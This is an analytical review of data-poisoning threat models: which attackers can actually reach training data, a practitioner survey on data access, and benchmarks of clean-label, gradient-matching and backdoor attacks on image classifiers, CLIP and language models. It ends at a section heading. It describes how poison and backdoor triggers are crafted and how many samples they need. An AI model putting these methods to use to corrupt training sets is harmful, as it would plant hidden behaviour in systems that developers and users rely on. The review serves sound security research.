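# Are data-poisoning threat models practical? Attacker access, realism and scale in attacks on machine-learning training pipelines

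## What does a data-poisoning threat model assume about the attacker?

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to make the resulting model behave as an attacker wants. Developers rarely produce all their training data themselves. They scrape web pages, download public datasets, log what users do and pay contractors to write and label examples. Anyone who can add material to one of these sources has some chance of influencing the model. According to a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), the first known attack, in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, malware detectors and language models. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) cites an industry survey that ranked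 poisoning as the largest concern in deploying machine learning.

Most published attacks are laboratory demonstrations in which the researchers also train the model they attack. Whether such an attack would work on someone else's training run depends on its threat model, which is the set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Two papers can both report a 90% success rate even if the attacker has only a web browser in one, and a copy of the victim's training set with permission to edit it in the other.

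Data poisoning is distinct from evasion and model poisoning. In evasion, the attacker leaves training alone and disguises an input to the finished model. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers directly with the training procedure or the model's parameters. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, complain that researchers use "poisoning" for both data and model poisoning, although model poisoning requires far more control over the victim.

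### Who can write to the training pipeline

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists the usual sources of a large language model's training data: web crawls, code repositories, books, forums, scientific articles, product documentation, synthetic data and instruction examples written by people. The general public has write access to many of these sources, meaning the ability to place or change data that a developer will train on. For example, a site owner can publish anything on their site, and a visitor can post wherever the owner provides a comment form.

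The next stage is collection, in which a crawler copies pages, often into Common Crawl, a public archive from which developers build many training sets. The developer's curation pipeline then extracts the text, removes duplicates and filters out what looks like junk. An outsider has no write access at either stage. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), site owners decide whether a page accepts outside text, crawler operators and developers decide what the crawl captures, and developers decide what survives filtering. The paper's attacker can still prepare by downloading publicly released filtering tools and running draft text through them.

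Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. By the time it starts, the dataset is on the developer's machines, so only an insider or an intruder can write to it. Post-training, which covers later stages such as supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, again gives outsiders a way to supply data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from external contractors and that an attacker could become one, though the feasibility of this route has been studied less. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on instruction-tuned models, assumes instead that a practitioner downloads an unverified dataset from a public repository such as Hugging Face and trains on it. Some customers outsource the whole training process. Cinà and colleagues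 treat this as a separate setting because the trainer is the attacker and the customer can only check the accuracy of the returned model.

Inputs that users write at deployment become training data only if the system learns from them, as some systems do. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) distinguishes an active attacker, who sends corrupted samples directly to a chatbot, spam filter or user-profile database that collects them, from a passive attacker, who puts them on the web and waits for them to be collected. Model output can also end up in later training sets as synthetic data, and if nobody has recorded where it came from, attack artifacts can reinforce themselves.

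### What the attacker wants

One goal is to lower the model's overall accuracy. The spam filter SpamBayes scored each word by how often it appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes a dictionary attack on it, in which the attacker sends messages containing an enormous list of words. After training on these messages, the filter gives every listed word a higher spam score and starts marking legitimate mail as spam. NIST notes that ordinary performance monitoring usually catches attacks of this type.

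An attacker who wants to cause one specific error has to attract less notice. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) considers a developer who wants a malware detector to accept one malicious Android app. The developer releases harmless apps that share some of its features, such as the permissions it requests. By training on these apps, the detector learns to associate those features with harmless software. The attack is meant to leave the detector's other results intact, and in the paper's experiments the poisoned detector kept about 99% of its original performance.

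The last of the usual goals is a backdoor, planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the 2017 experiment that started this line of work on neural networks, researchers digitally added stickers to training images of stop signs and changed the labels. The model then read ordinary signs correctly but misread those with stickers. For a language model, the trigger may be a fixed phrase, but Fendley and colleagues also collect attacks that use a writing style or a sentence structure. Backdoors are the only attacks in NIST's scheme that require control of both the training data and the later input, but the attacker would not need to control the input if ordinary users produced the trigger by accident.

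A fourth, rarer goal is to violate privacy. In 2022, Cinà and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack with this goal, but *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes one. The attacker targets a secret in the training data, such as a social security number, by adding records that nearly match it, and training pushes the model away from those near matches. The version that explicitly penalizes the near matches requires a modified training objective as well as poisoned records, so it is model poisoning by the definition above.

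### How papers measure an attack

Attack success rate is the share of test attempts in which the attacker's behaviour appears. In the notation of Fendley and colleagues, slightly simplified, it is

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(x,y)\in T} F(y, M(x))$$

where *T* is the set of test inputs the attacker cares about, *M* is the poisoned model, and *F* is 1 when the output counts as a success and 0 when it doesn't. (*F* can take values in between, for instance to grade how insulting a reply is.) The measurement starts after the victim has trained on the poison. A rate of 95% therefore carries no information about the inclusion probability, the chance that one attempt to plant content ends with that content in the final training set.

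Papers state the amount of poison as either a poison rate (the poisoned share of all training data) or a poison count (the number of poisoned documents or examples). The rate depends on the unit used. In a representative *PoisonForge* configuration, the attacker adds 10 instruction-and-response pairs, which make up about 1% of the examples but 1.8% of the tokens, the word fragments a language model reads (roughly 3,000 of 171,000). A rate also doesn't show how much poison the attacker must supply. Earlier work on pretraining assumed an attacker with 0.1% of the data. For the largest training set that Souly and colleagues used, 260 billion tokens, that comes to 260 million tokens, or around 155,000 documents of the length they planted. They state their own attacker's budget as a count, and they found that the count determines whether the attack succeeds.

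In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples carry labels a human checker would accept. This restriction on the attacker is often realistic, because someone who submits a file to a malware-scanning service doesn't choose the verdict. NIST adds that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples. Suciu and colleagues tested whether their own attack could meet the restriction. They built 19,632 working Android apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, which pools the verdicts of many antivirus products. They had to exclude 7,785 of these because VirusTotal now classified the supposedly harmless starting app as malicious. Of the other 11,847, 89% passed as benign.

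### Knowledge, access and budget

Attackers are usually classed by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and settings; a black-box attacker knows almost nothing; and a gray-box attacker falls in between. White-box assumptions can be sensible when the purpose is to prove limits on the damage, because a limit that holds against a strong attacker also holds against weaker ones. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) takes this approach, with an attacker who knows the training data, the architecture and the parameter values at every training step, and who can replace a set number of training points. But when a paper reports a successful attack, each generous assumption about the attacker narrows the set of real people who could carry it out.

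The term "black-box" also covers different levels of attacker knowledge. Suciu and colleagues found one paper whose black-box adversary knew the full feature representation and another whose adversary saw only raw data. Cinà and colleagues note that most black-box poisoning relies on a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker trains on similar data, so the attacker must at least be able to get such data.

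The FAIL model of Suciu and colleagues replaces the single scale with four dimensions. Features (F) are the measured attributes that the victim's model uses, and this dimension covers how many of them the attacker can read. Algorithm (A) covers whether the attacker knows the type of model and how the victim trains it. Instances (I) is the overlap between the training examples the attacker holds and those the victim uses. Leverage (L) is the subset of features the attacker can change. Budget, such as a cap on the number of poisoned examples, is a separate constraint. For each dimension, the reader of a paper asks whether it sets a limit on the attacker and whether the attack was tested under that limit. If a limit is left unstated, the paper is making an implicit assumption about the attacker.

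To show that the grading matters, experiments on the Android example weakened the attacker one dimension at a time, across 1,717 attacks. The attacker first tests the attack on a surrogate model, so there are two success rates, one on the surrogate and one on the victim.

| What the attacker lacks | Dimension | Success in rehearsal | Success on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (white-box) | – | 50% | 50% |
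| 80% of the features | F | 79% | 3% |
| 40% of the features | F | 77% | 12% |
| The victim's learning algorithm | A | 42% | 33% |
| 90% of the training examples | I | 69% | 27% |
| Power to change features outside the app's manifest file | L | 32% | 32% |

The attacker who knows a fifth of the features expects to succeed 80% of the time but almost always fails. Limiting an attacker doesn't reduce success by a similar amount on every system. On an image classifier, hiding 39% of each image from the attacker lowered success from 70% to 63%, and letting the attacker change only three quarters of the pixels raised it to 78%, probably because smaller changes made the poison less conspicuous. For a language model trained on raw web text, knowledge of the features (the F dimension) arguably matters much less, since the features are the words on the page. An outsider there mostly lacks knowledge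 of the other training data and any control over what the curation pipeline keeps.

### Injecting new data and altering stored data

A threat model may assume that the attacker can inject new training samples or alter samples the victim already holds, and papers don't always separate the two. In Lu and colleagues' formulation of injection, the victim trains on the union of a clean set and a poisoned set, and the attacker chooses only the poisoned set. They regard alteration as less realistic because an outsider would have to break into the victim's database to edit the samples. An attacker with full access to that database could poison every sample, whereas injection always leaves the clean samples in the dataset.

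Attackers can sometimes change stored records without a breach. Suciu and colleagues attacked a system that predicts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit, partly from what people post about them on Twitter. The attacker can't add a vulnerability, because the list comes from public databases, but can post tweets about those already on it and so change their recorded features. When the attacker couldn't change the other features, the attack succeeded only 6% of the time. Against a predictor of corporate data breaches, the attack succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker had limited leverage over the inputs and 63% in a scenario with more. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work on datasets that consist of web addresses, in which the attacker buys a listed address and changes what is there. Fendley and colleagues found almost no research on deletion attacks, which remove data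 so that a model learns the wrong thing.

### Five tests

A threat model describes a practical attack only if a plausible attacker can pass all of the following.

1. Can the attacker write the data? A comment form or a public dataset will do for injection. Alteration usually takes a breach or an inside job.
2. Does the attacker know enough to craft it? Gibberish after a trigger phrase takes very little knowledge of the victim, while an attack optimised against a particular model may take nearly all of it.
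3. Can the attacker supply enough of it? The answer needs a count and a cost. Fake accounts, domains and contractors' jobs all have a price.
4. Will it get past curation and later training? Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers worked with Souly and colleagues, argues that the main obstacle for attackers has been getting data they control into a training set at all, more than the exact number of examples, and that designing poison to withstand post-training is a further challenge.
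5. Does the attacker benefit at deployment? Somebody has to run the poisoned model on the right input, trigger included if there is one, and the result has to be worth more to the attacker than the effort of planting it.

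## How much access do published attacks assume, and how much do organisations give?

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) uses a survey of 271 practitioners to examine how often outsiders can reach training data, and compares their answers with the access that attackers have in published papers. Its information on published attacks comes from the review by Cinà and colleagues, of which Kathrin Grosse is joint first author.

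### How much data published attacks alter

The review covers about 45 attacks, nearly all on image classifiers, and sorts them by the share of the training set they poisoned: up to 10%, up to 30%, or more. Grosse and colleagues count 16 papers on lowering a model's accuracy, of which 13 altered 10–30% of the data and three altered more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 altered 10–30% and 12 altered less than 10%. Some exceptions used under 3%. The counts don't show whether an attack would have worked with less poison, and they predate the low-budget attacks on language models.

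Some attacks need many poisoned examples because each one has only a small effect. In a clean-label attack, for instance, the attacker can change each image only slightly, so they change more of them. Cinà and colleagues single out two such attacks on neural networks in which the attacker controls almost the entire training set, and find it unsurprising that poisoning works under those conditions. A single attacker would struggle to control a large part of a dataset collected from the open web or from many separate contributors.

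Many of these attacks also assume a lot of knowledge. Cinà and colleagues write the attacker's task as two nested optimisation problems:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(V, M, \theta^{*}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p^{\delta}, M, \theta)$$

The attacker picks changes *δ*, from an allowed set *Δ*, to the poisoned samples *D<sub>p</sub>*. The victim then trains model *M* on those samples and the clean data *D*, producing parameters *θ\**. The attacker wants the trained model's error *L* on separate validation data *V* to be as large as possible. To find the best changes, the attacker needs *D* and *M*, or good substitutes for them, and must work out how each change would affect the victim's training. With the standard gradient method, computing time grows with the cube of the number of parameters, which is too slow for modern networks, so researchers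 use approximations.

They also object to how some researchers study attacks aimed at one particular input, optimising the poison against a specific image and then measuring success on that same image. An attacker whose target will pass in front of a camera can't know the lighting or angle in advance, and the attack may fail on a slightly different picture.

Cinà and colleagues accept such threat models as worst-case tests but argue that researchers can learn little about production systems from the results. They ask researchers to limit what the attacker knows and the share of the data the attacker controls, and to test attacks on real applications with defenders in place.

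### What practitioners said about their own data

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) had already surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks on their systems, and some reported poisoning. Nobody knew how many companies gave outsiders the access that poisoning requires, which was one reason for the larger survey.

The team recruited from 21 April to 6 July 2023 through personal contacts, Twitter, LinkedIn and Slack groups for machine-learning practitioners. They did not pay participants, and they screened out people who said they worked only with tools like ChatGPT. Of the 271 participants, 201 answered all 43 questions and 70 answered some. About half had models in production. A third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and roughly three quarters worked at companies headquartered in North America or Europe.

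Each participant answered for one project of their choice. The questionnaire asked whether the project's training data, test data, model and outputs were accessible to third parties, under access control, or not accessible at all. It also asked what share of the training data came from public sources such as the internet, and whether the project used models that someone else had trained.

Training data was closed to third parties for 71.6% of participants and public for 6.6%. A standard backdoor attack also requires access to the model's inputs at test time, and only 4.7% of participants, about 13 people, allowed third parties access to both training and test data. Ten of the 32 backdoor papers study attacks that need no trigger at test time, so for those the 6.6% with public training data is the better comparison. Almost half (48.1%) fine-tuned a third-party model, which an attacker could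 have poisoned before the company downloaded it.

"Accessible" is ambiguous. A company that publishes its dataset for download could truthfully say that third parties can access it, even if no outsider can change a record, so the 6.6% may overstate write access. The 71.6% may overstate how often attackers lack access. The published results have only two categories, open to third parties and closed to them, so Grosse and colleagues evidently counted "under access control" as closed. They describe this middle level as access for employees and clients, and either group could include an attacker.

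### How closed training data can still be poisoned

Restricting access to a finished dataset does not remove any poison that entered when the company collected text or images from places where anyone can post. Companies accept this risk because controlled data collection is expensive. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that not every organisation can afford to collect and label its data in a controlled setting. As defences, they recommend access control, records of who changed what, and data collection at varied times and places.

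Among participants with closed training data, 47.1% used no public data at all. But about 42% took at least 1% of their data from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters of it. (These shares correspond to whole numbers of people only if the base is 121 participants, whereas 71.6% of the sample is 194. Perhaps the calculation kept only those who had answered "not accessible at all".)

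Grosse and colleagues then set the public share for the whole sample beside the poison rates in the literature.

| Share of training data | Papers on lowering accuracy that alter this much | Backdoor papers that alter this much | Participants with this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 3 | 0 | under 30.3% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% |
| Less than 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
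| None | – | – | 30.3% |

A further 20.7% of participants gave no answer. The entries with "under" are estimates because the answer options didn't match the bands. The single paper in the third row is an addition to the original 16.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that companies tend to take either a large share of their data from public sources or none, while researchers mostly study the rare cases in between. Those cases seem rare partly because the questionnaire's options jump from 10–15% to 25–50%, so a participant whose project used 20% public data had no correct option.

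The comparison also understates how many participants an attack can reach. In the paper's own example, an attack has to alter 5% of the training data, which puts it in the "less than 10%" row. That row describes 20.4% of participants, some of whom use less than 5% public data and so are not exposed. But the attack also works against participants who use more than 5%, and counting everyone who uses at least that much raises the figure to 40.6%.

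The same reasoning applies to the 10–30% attacks that the authors consider too generous. If we remove the participants who gave no answer, use no public data or get less than 10% of their data from public sources, around 29% of the sample remains. These participants either get at least 10% of their data from public sources or don't know how much they get. An attack that needs 10% of the data could therefore fit up to 29% of the sample, much more than the 10.7% in the table, and an attack that needs 5% could fit up to about 41%.

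Both figures are still upper limits, because no attacker controls all public data. If a company takes 60% of its training data from the web, an attacker who wants 5% of the total must control one in twelve of those web records. Grosse and colleagues add that they don't know what quality checks companies run on public data. Percentages can also understate the risk. If a small, fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, a company that takes 1% of a very large dataset from the web may still take in enough of them for an attack to succeed.

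### From a share of projects to a share of users

The survey's headline percentages are based on all 271 participants, including those who skipped questions. On access to training data, 71.6% had closed data and 6.6% had public data, which leaves 21.8% in neither category. If all of these people skipped the question, as the two-category coding suggests, about 92% of those who answered had closed data and 8% had public data. If they all had public data instead, the public share of the whole sample would be 28%.

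Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at around 6 percentage points, which applies to a share near one half. For a share of 4.7%, the usual formula gives about 2.5 points either way. But the formula assumes a random sample, and the team recruited English-speaking practitioners through its contacts and online groups. The answers were also self-reported, so they cover only the routes into the data that participants knew about, and the authors accept that real exposure may be higher.

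A bigger difficulty is that the survey counts every project equally. If 99 closed projects had 1,000 users each and one language model trained on web pages had 100 million, only 1% of the projects would be open to poisoning through the web, but that one project would have 99.9% of the users. The survey results can't be converted into a share of users because respondents weren't asked how many people used each system.

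It also reached few projects similar to that language model. More than half of the participants worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 features, and few used datasets as large as ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled images. In this sample, participants with more AI experience and companies with more mature AI projects took somewhat less of their training data from public sources (the correlations were about −0.23 and −0.24). That pattern does not fit the developers of large language models, who are experienced but depend heavily on web text.

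Participants answered in mid-2023, before AI agents were in wide use. The questionnaire had no items on user feedback, logged conversations or the material an agent reads while it works, all of which a developer might later train on. The 71.6% is therefore best read as applying to ordinary company models in 2023. For those models, it is fairly strong evidence that a threat model with direct third-party access to the training data is unusual.

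### Surveys and interviews since then

Later surveys have mostly covered concerns or incidents. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, recruited at a 2023 conference and through a university alumni board, for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, but the small sample makes this a weak result, and it has no bearing on access. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* covered in December 2025, 52% of respondents cited data exposure as a concern and 10% cited data poisoning.

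In a 2025 survey of 3,001 security managers in the UK and the US by IO, which sells a security and privacy compliance platform, 26% said their organisation had fallen victim to data poisoning in the past year. That is about four times the share of Grosse and colleagues' participants with public training data. Both results could be right, because poison can also arrive through public sources, insiders or a break-in. But the 26% may not reflect the true rate of successful attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* defines poisoning to include attackers who "seek to interfere" with training data, which would include failed attempts. Managers may also miss some attacks, since a well-made backdoor leaves the model's ordinary performance intact.

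For language models, the closest thing to an update on the research side is a position paper, *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025). It tabulates the threat models in existing work and finds that most assume, without enough justification, that an attacker can inject or modify data. It mainly objects that developers supervise the creation and labelling of instruction and preference data, which ordinary users usually can't reach. This is a reasonable objection to threat models that assume an anonymous outsider, but a weaker one when the attacker is a contractor who writes the examples. The paper also doesn't measure how often developers' controls work.

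Companies that build on someone else's model may be unable to supply such a measurement. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that government practitioners at a July 2025 meeting complained that the training data behind the models they use is not public. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants at an industry meeting that September found it hard to choose third-party models they could trust. The same problem affects the 2023 survey. The 48.1% who fine-tuned a third-party model could report who had access to their own fine-tuning data, but usually only the model's original developer would know who had been able to write to the rest of the training data.

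## Do attacks on image classifiers work outside their original test conditions?

Even when an attacker has write access to a few training images, whether the poison works depends on how the victim trains the model. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers tried many poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. Several of the best-known attacks failed when other researchers changed the network or the training routine. Most of the attacks that held up better were designed to withstand such changes or supplied wrong labels along with the images.

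### Choosing poison by optimisation

An attacker who can set labels has an easy way to make a model misread one particular image, which is to add that image to the training data with the wrong label. A clean-label attacker has to get the same effect from small changes to correctly labelled images. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, give the example of an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to classify one particular bag as safe. In their notation, slightly simplified, the attacker solves

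$$\min_{\Delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *x<sup>t</sup>* is the image of the bag, *y*<sup>adv</sup> is the label "safe", *F* is the network with parameters *θ*, and the loss *L* measures its error. The attacker chooses *Δ<sub>i</sub>*, the change to training image *x<sub>i</sub>*, for only a small number of images. No pixel may change by more than a set limit, typically 8 or 16 steps on a 255-step scale, so that a human checker still accepts the true label *y<sub>i</sub>*. The right-hand side is the victim's ordinary training on all *N* images. This nested structure is called a bilevel problem. The formula that Cinà and colleagues give for lowering accuracy has the same structure, except that the attacker wants high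 error everywhere instead of low error on one wrong answer.

Nobody can solve the problem directly for a deep network. A changed pixel affects the final parameters only through training, so an exact calculation would have to trace its influence through every training step. MetaPoison, an earlier attack from 2020, traces this influence through only two steps, but does so on 24 copies of the network. Geiping and colleagues put the computation required at the equivalent of 8,893 passes through the training data, and estimate that poisoning ImageNet this way would take more than 500 GPU-days. The attacker also needs the victim's model and data, or good substitutes.

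### Feature collision and gradient matching

Researchers therefore looked for cheaper objectives. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used the fact that a network's last layer classifies an image from a list of numbers, called features, which the earlier layers compute. Their attacker picks a target *t*, say a photograph of a fish, and a base image *b*, say a dog, and looks for a poisoned image *p*:

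$$p=\arg\min_{x}\ \|f(x)-f(t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|^2$$

The function *f* gives an image's features. In this attack, called feature collision, the first term moves the poison's features towards those of the fish, and the second keeps its pixels close to the dog's, so a labeller calls it a dog. When the victim retrains the last layer, the boundary between the classes moves so that the poison falls on the dog side, and the fish tends to fall there too because its features are similar.

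A single poisoned image was enough to make a dog-or-fish classifier mislabel a chosen target image in all 1,099 trials. But the conditions made the attack easy. The victim kept the earlier layers fixed, and the attacker had an exact copy of them. The last layer also had 2,048 weights for only 1,801 training images, so it was bound to fit the poison. When the victim retrained every layer, the earlier layers learned to represent the poison like other images of its own class and no longer like the target. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned images and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

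Poisoning is also harder for an attacker without a copy of the victim's earlier layers because, according to *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), two images with nearly identical features in one network may be far apart in another. The paper's convex polytope attack surrounds the target with several poisons, which the attacker can craft on several networks at once.

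Gradient matching, the method of Geiping and colleagues, uses the training signal instead of the features. Every training image contributes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the parameters to change the error on that image. The attacker first computes *g<sub>t</sub>*, the gradient that the mislabelled target would have contributed, and then alters the poisons until their combined gradient *g<sub>p</sub>* points the same way, by minimising

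$$1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

The attack tries to alter training images so that each training step on them also moves the network towards the wrong answer on a chosen target image. The attacker needs one trained network and the images to be altered, but not the rest of the training set. Poisoning ImageNet took less than four GPU-hours. With 0.05% of the images altered, a ResNet-18 (a common image network) that the victim trained from scratch misclassified the target 80% of the time.

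The victim's training routine can still make the attack less effective if the attacker hasn't planned for it. Many developers randomly crop and flip their training images, a practice called augmentation. On CIFAR-10, a version of the attack that ignored augmentation succeeded every time against a victim who didn't use augmentation, but 32.5% of the time against one who did. When the attacker simulated the crops and flips while crafting the poison, the success rate against the victim who used augmentation rose to 91%.

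Geiping and colleagues also uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose model they couldn't inspect. The attacker's label was among the top five predictions in all five runs but the top prediction in only one. They tried a single target and allowed pixel changes four times as large as in the 80% result.

### What happened when the test conditions changed

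Each team had tested its attack differently. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the original tests of four well-known attacks, then changed one condition at a time. Two of the attacks were feature collision and convex polytope. The other two were backdoors triggered by a small patch. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker distorts correctly labelled images and adds the patch to them. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker uses feature collision so that no patch appears in the training images. The table gives success rates over 100 trials.

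| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt original test | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training algorithm, with augmentation | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 steps | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Pretraining on a separate dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
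| Attacker doesn't know the architecture | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

Two of the unchanged figures aren't evidence of robustness. The original convex polytope test already used ResNet-18, and the original clean-label backdoor test already had different networks for attacker and victim. (The paper's main text gives the convex polytope attack 19% with augmentation, where its appendix gives 12%.)

Some of the original tests gave the attacker advantages it wouldn't have against a real victim. Three of the attacks were presented as attacks on transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a network trained on one dataset to another, but the tests used overlapping images for both stages. Once the two datasets were separate, only the convex polytope attack kept working well. Some poisoned images were also too visibly altered to count as clean. Without a limit on pixel changes, feature collision made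 one cat picture unrecognisable. The attacks also depended heavily on the exact target picture, a weakness that Cinà and colleagues criticise too. When the researchers mirrored the target at test time, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time and the convex polytope attack 40%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested six attacks under the same rules. For networks trained from scratch, with 500 poisoned images among CIFAR-10's 50,000, five of the six succeeded less than 3% of the time. The sixth, gradient matching, averaged 26%, with 45% on ResNet-18, the network available to the attacker, and 8% on VGG11, an older design. In their own run of the benchmark, Geiping and colleagues reached 35% on VGG11 by crafting the poison on a mixture of all three victim architectures. An attacker who can narrow the victim's network to a short list therefore does much better than one who guesses wrong.

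An attack is also more likely to succeed if the victim downloads a public network and retrains only the last layer, because the attacker can download the same network. Bullseye polytope, a refinement of the convex polytope attack, then succeeded 85% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with about 9% when the victim had used a different network. Shafahi and colleagues argue that assuming full knowledge is reasonable because developers often reuse standard pretrained networks, and almost half the practitioners in the 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues did fine-tune a third-party model. Full knowledge of the pretrained layers is therefore one of the more believable white-box assumptions.

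### Why percentage budgets mislead

Most of these papers state the attacker's budget as a poison rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1% and varied the size of the training set, from 5 poisons in 500 images to 500 in 50,000. As the training set grew, the success rate of the clean-label backdoor rose from 6% to 92%, while that of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%. Which attack looked stronger therefore depended on the size of the training set.

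A poisoning budget stated as a percentage of the whole dataset also doesn't show how much of one class the attacker must control. Gradient matching alters only images that already carry the label the attacker wants the model to predict. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 0.05% of the dataset is half of an average class. CIFAR-10 has only ten, so a 1% budget is a tenth of one class.

To see whether an outsider could control that much, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the name of each CIFAR-10 class and counted the sources of the first 100 results. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class. An attacker who held 10% of one class in a dataset like ImageNet would have 0.01% of the total, a fifth of what gradient matching used. The search covered only ten words and the first 100 results for each, but it gives some reason to doubt that one website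 could supply enough clean-label poison.

### A recent rerun with harder targets

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, reran attacks from the 2021 benchmark and looked at individual targets instead of averages. They assumed the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training scheme. They used gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 images of planes, with nine possible wrong labels for each image and eight trials per combination. The attack's average success rate was 79%. It worked every time for 59% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17% of them.

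That average doesn't show that the attack has improved, although it is well above the 45% that gradient matching reached on the same type of network in a 2021 benchmark. Xu and colleagues made 40 passes through the training data where the benchmark made 200, and all their targets in this experiment came from one class.

The hardest images to poison were generally those that clean networks, trained without poison, classified correctly throughout training. For pictures of dogs, cutting the poison from 1% to 0.1% of the training set lowered the attack's success rate on these images from 96% to 26%. On images that clean networks often got wrong, it fell only from 99% to 66%. Some of the easy targets hardly needed an attack, since in a wider experiment the clean network already gave the attacker's chosen label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label. An attacker who needs to get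 a particular bag past a scanner can't choose an easier target, so the lower success rates are probably more relevant. The pattern didn't hold on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where the hardest images to poison were sometimes those that clean networks got wrong.

### Backdoors that need no knowledge of the victim

Most of this difficulty disappears if the attacker can choose the labels. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor any of the clean training data. They attacked a face-recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Five poisoned images were enough to make the system identify near-copies of one photograph as a person the attacker had chosen. With around 50, the attacker could make people wearing a particular pair of glasses pass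 for that person more than 90% of the time.

The attacker used no optimisation, and only put the trigger on photographs of other people and labelled them with the chosen person's name. The threat model therefore assumes little knowledge but considerable access, and Chen and colleagues imagine an insider or an intruder in the company's data-collection team. The dataset had about 470 images per person on average, so 50 poisoned images are under 0.01% of the dataset but around a tenth of the images under the chosen person's name.

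An outsider can supply wrong labels if nobody checks them. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions taken from the web. Its developers don't review the pairs by hand, so whoever publishes an image also writes its label. To make the model misread one image, the attacker publishes it several times with captions that describe something else. Three such pairs in a dataset of 3 million gave a 40% success rate. A backdoor attack needed 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, to reach 50%.

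These attacks also depended more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the dataset. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 examples or 3 million. With 75 pairs, it weakened once the dataset passed a million examples. Souly and colleagues later found a similar pattern in language models. Larger networks were also easier to backdoor. The attack never worked on a model with 1 million parameters but worked consistently on one with 30 million.

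For an outsider, this threat model is much more plausible than those of the clean-label attacks. The attacker can post images or buy a lapsed domain that an image dataset still points to, and doesn't control how anyone later uses the model. However, Carlini and Terzis put the poison into the dataset themselves, so their success rates don't account for the chance that poisoned images would be included. They argue that automated cleaning wouldn't stop an attacker because it is designed to remove noise, but they didn't test this on a real collection run.

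Some later papers assume the attacker has more access than this. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) assumes full control over the training process, so its results don't carry over to an attacker who can only post images.

### Why lowering overall accuracy takes more poison

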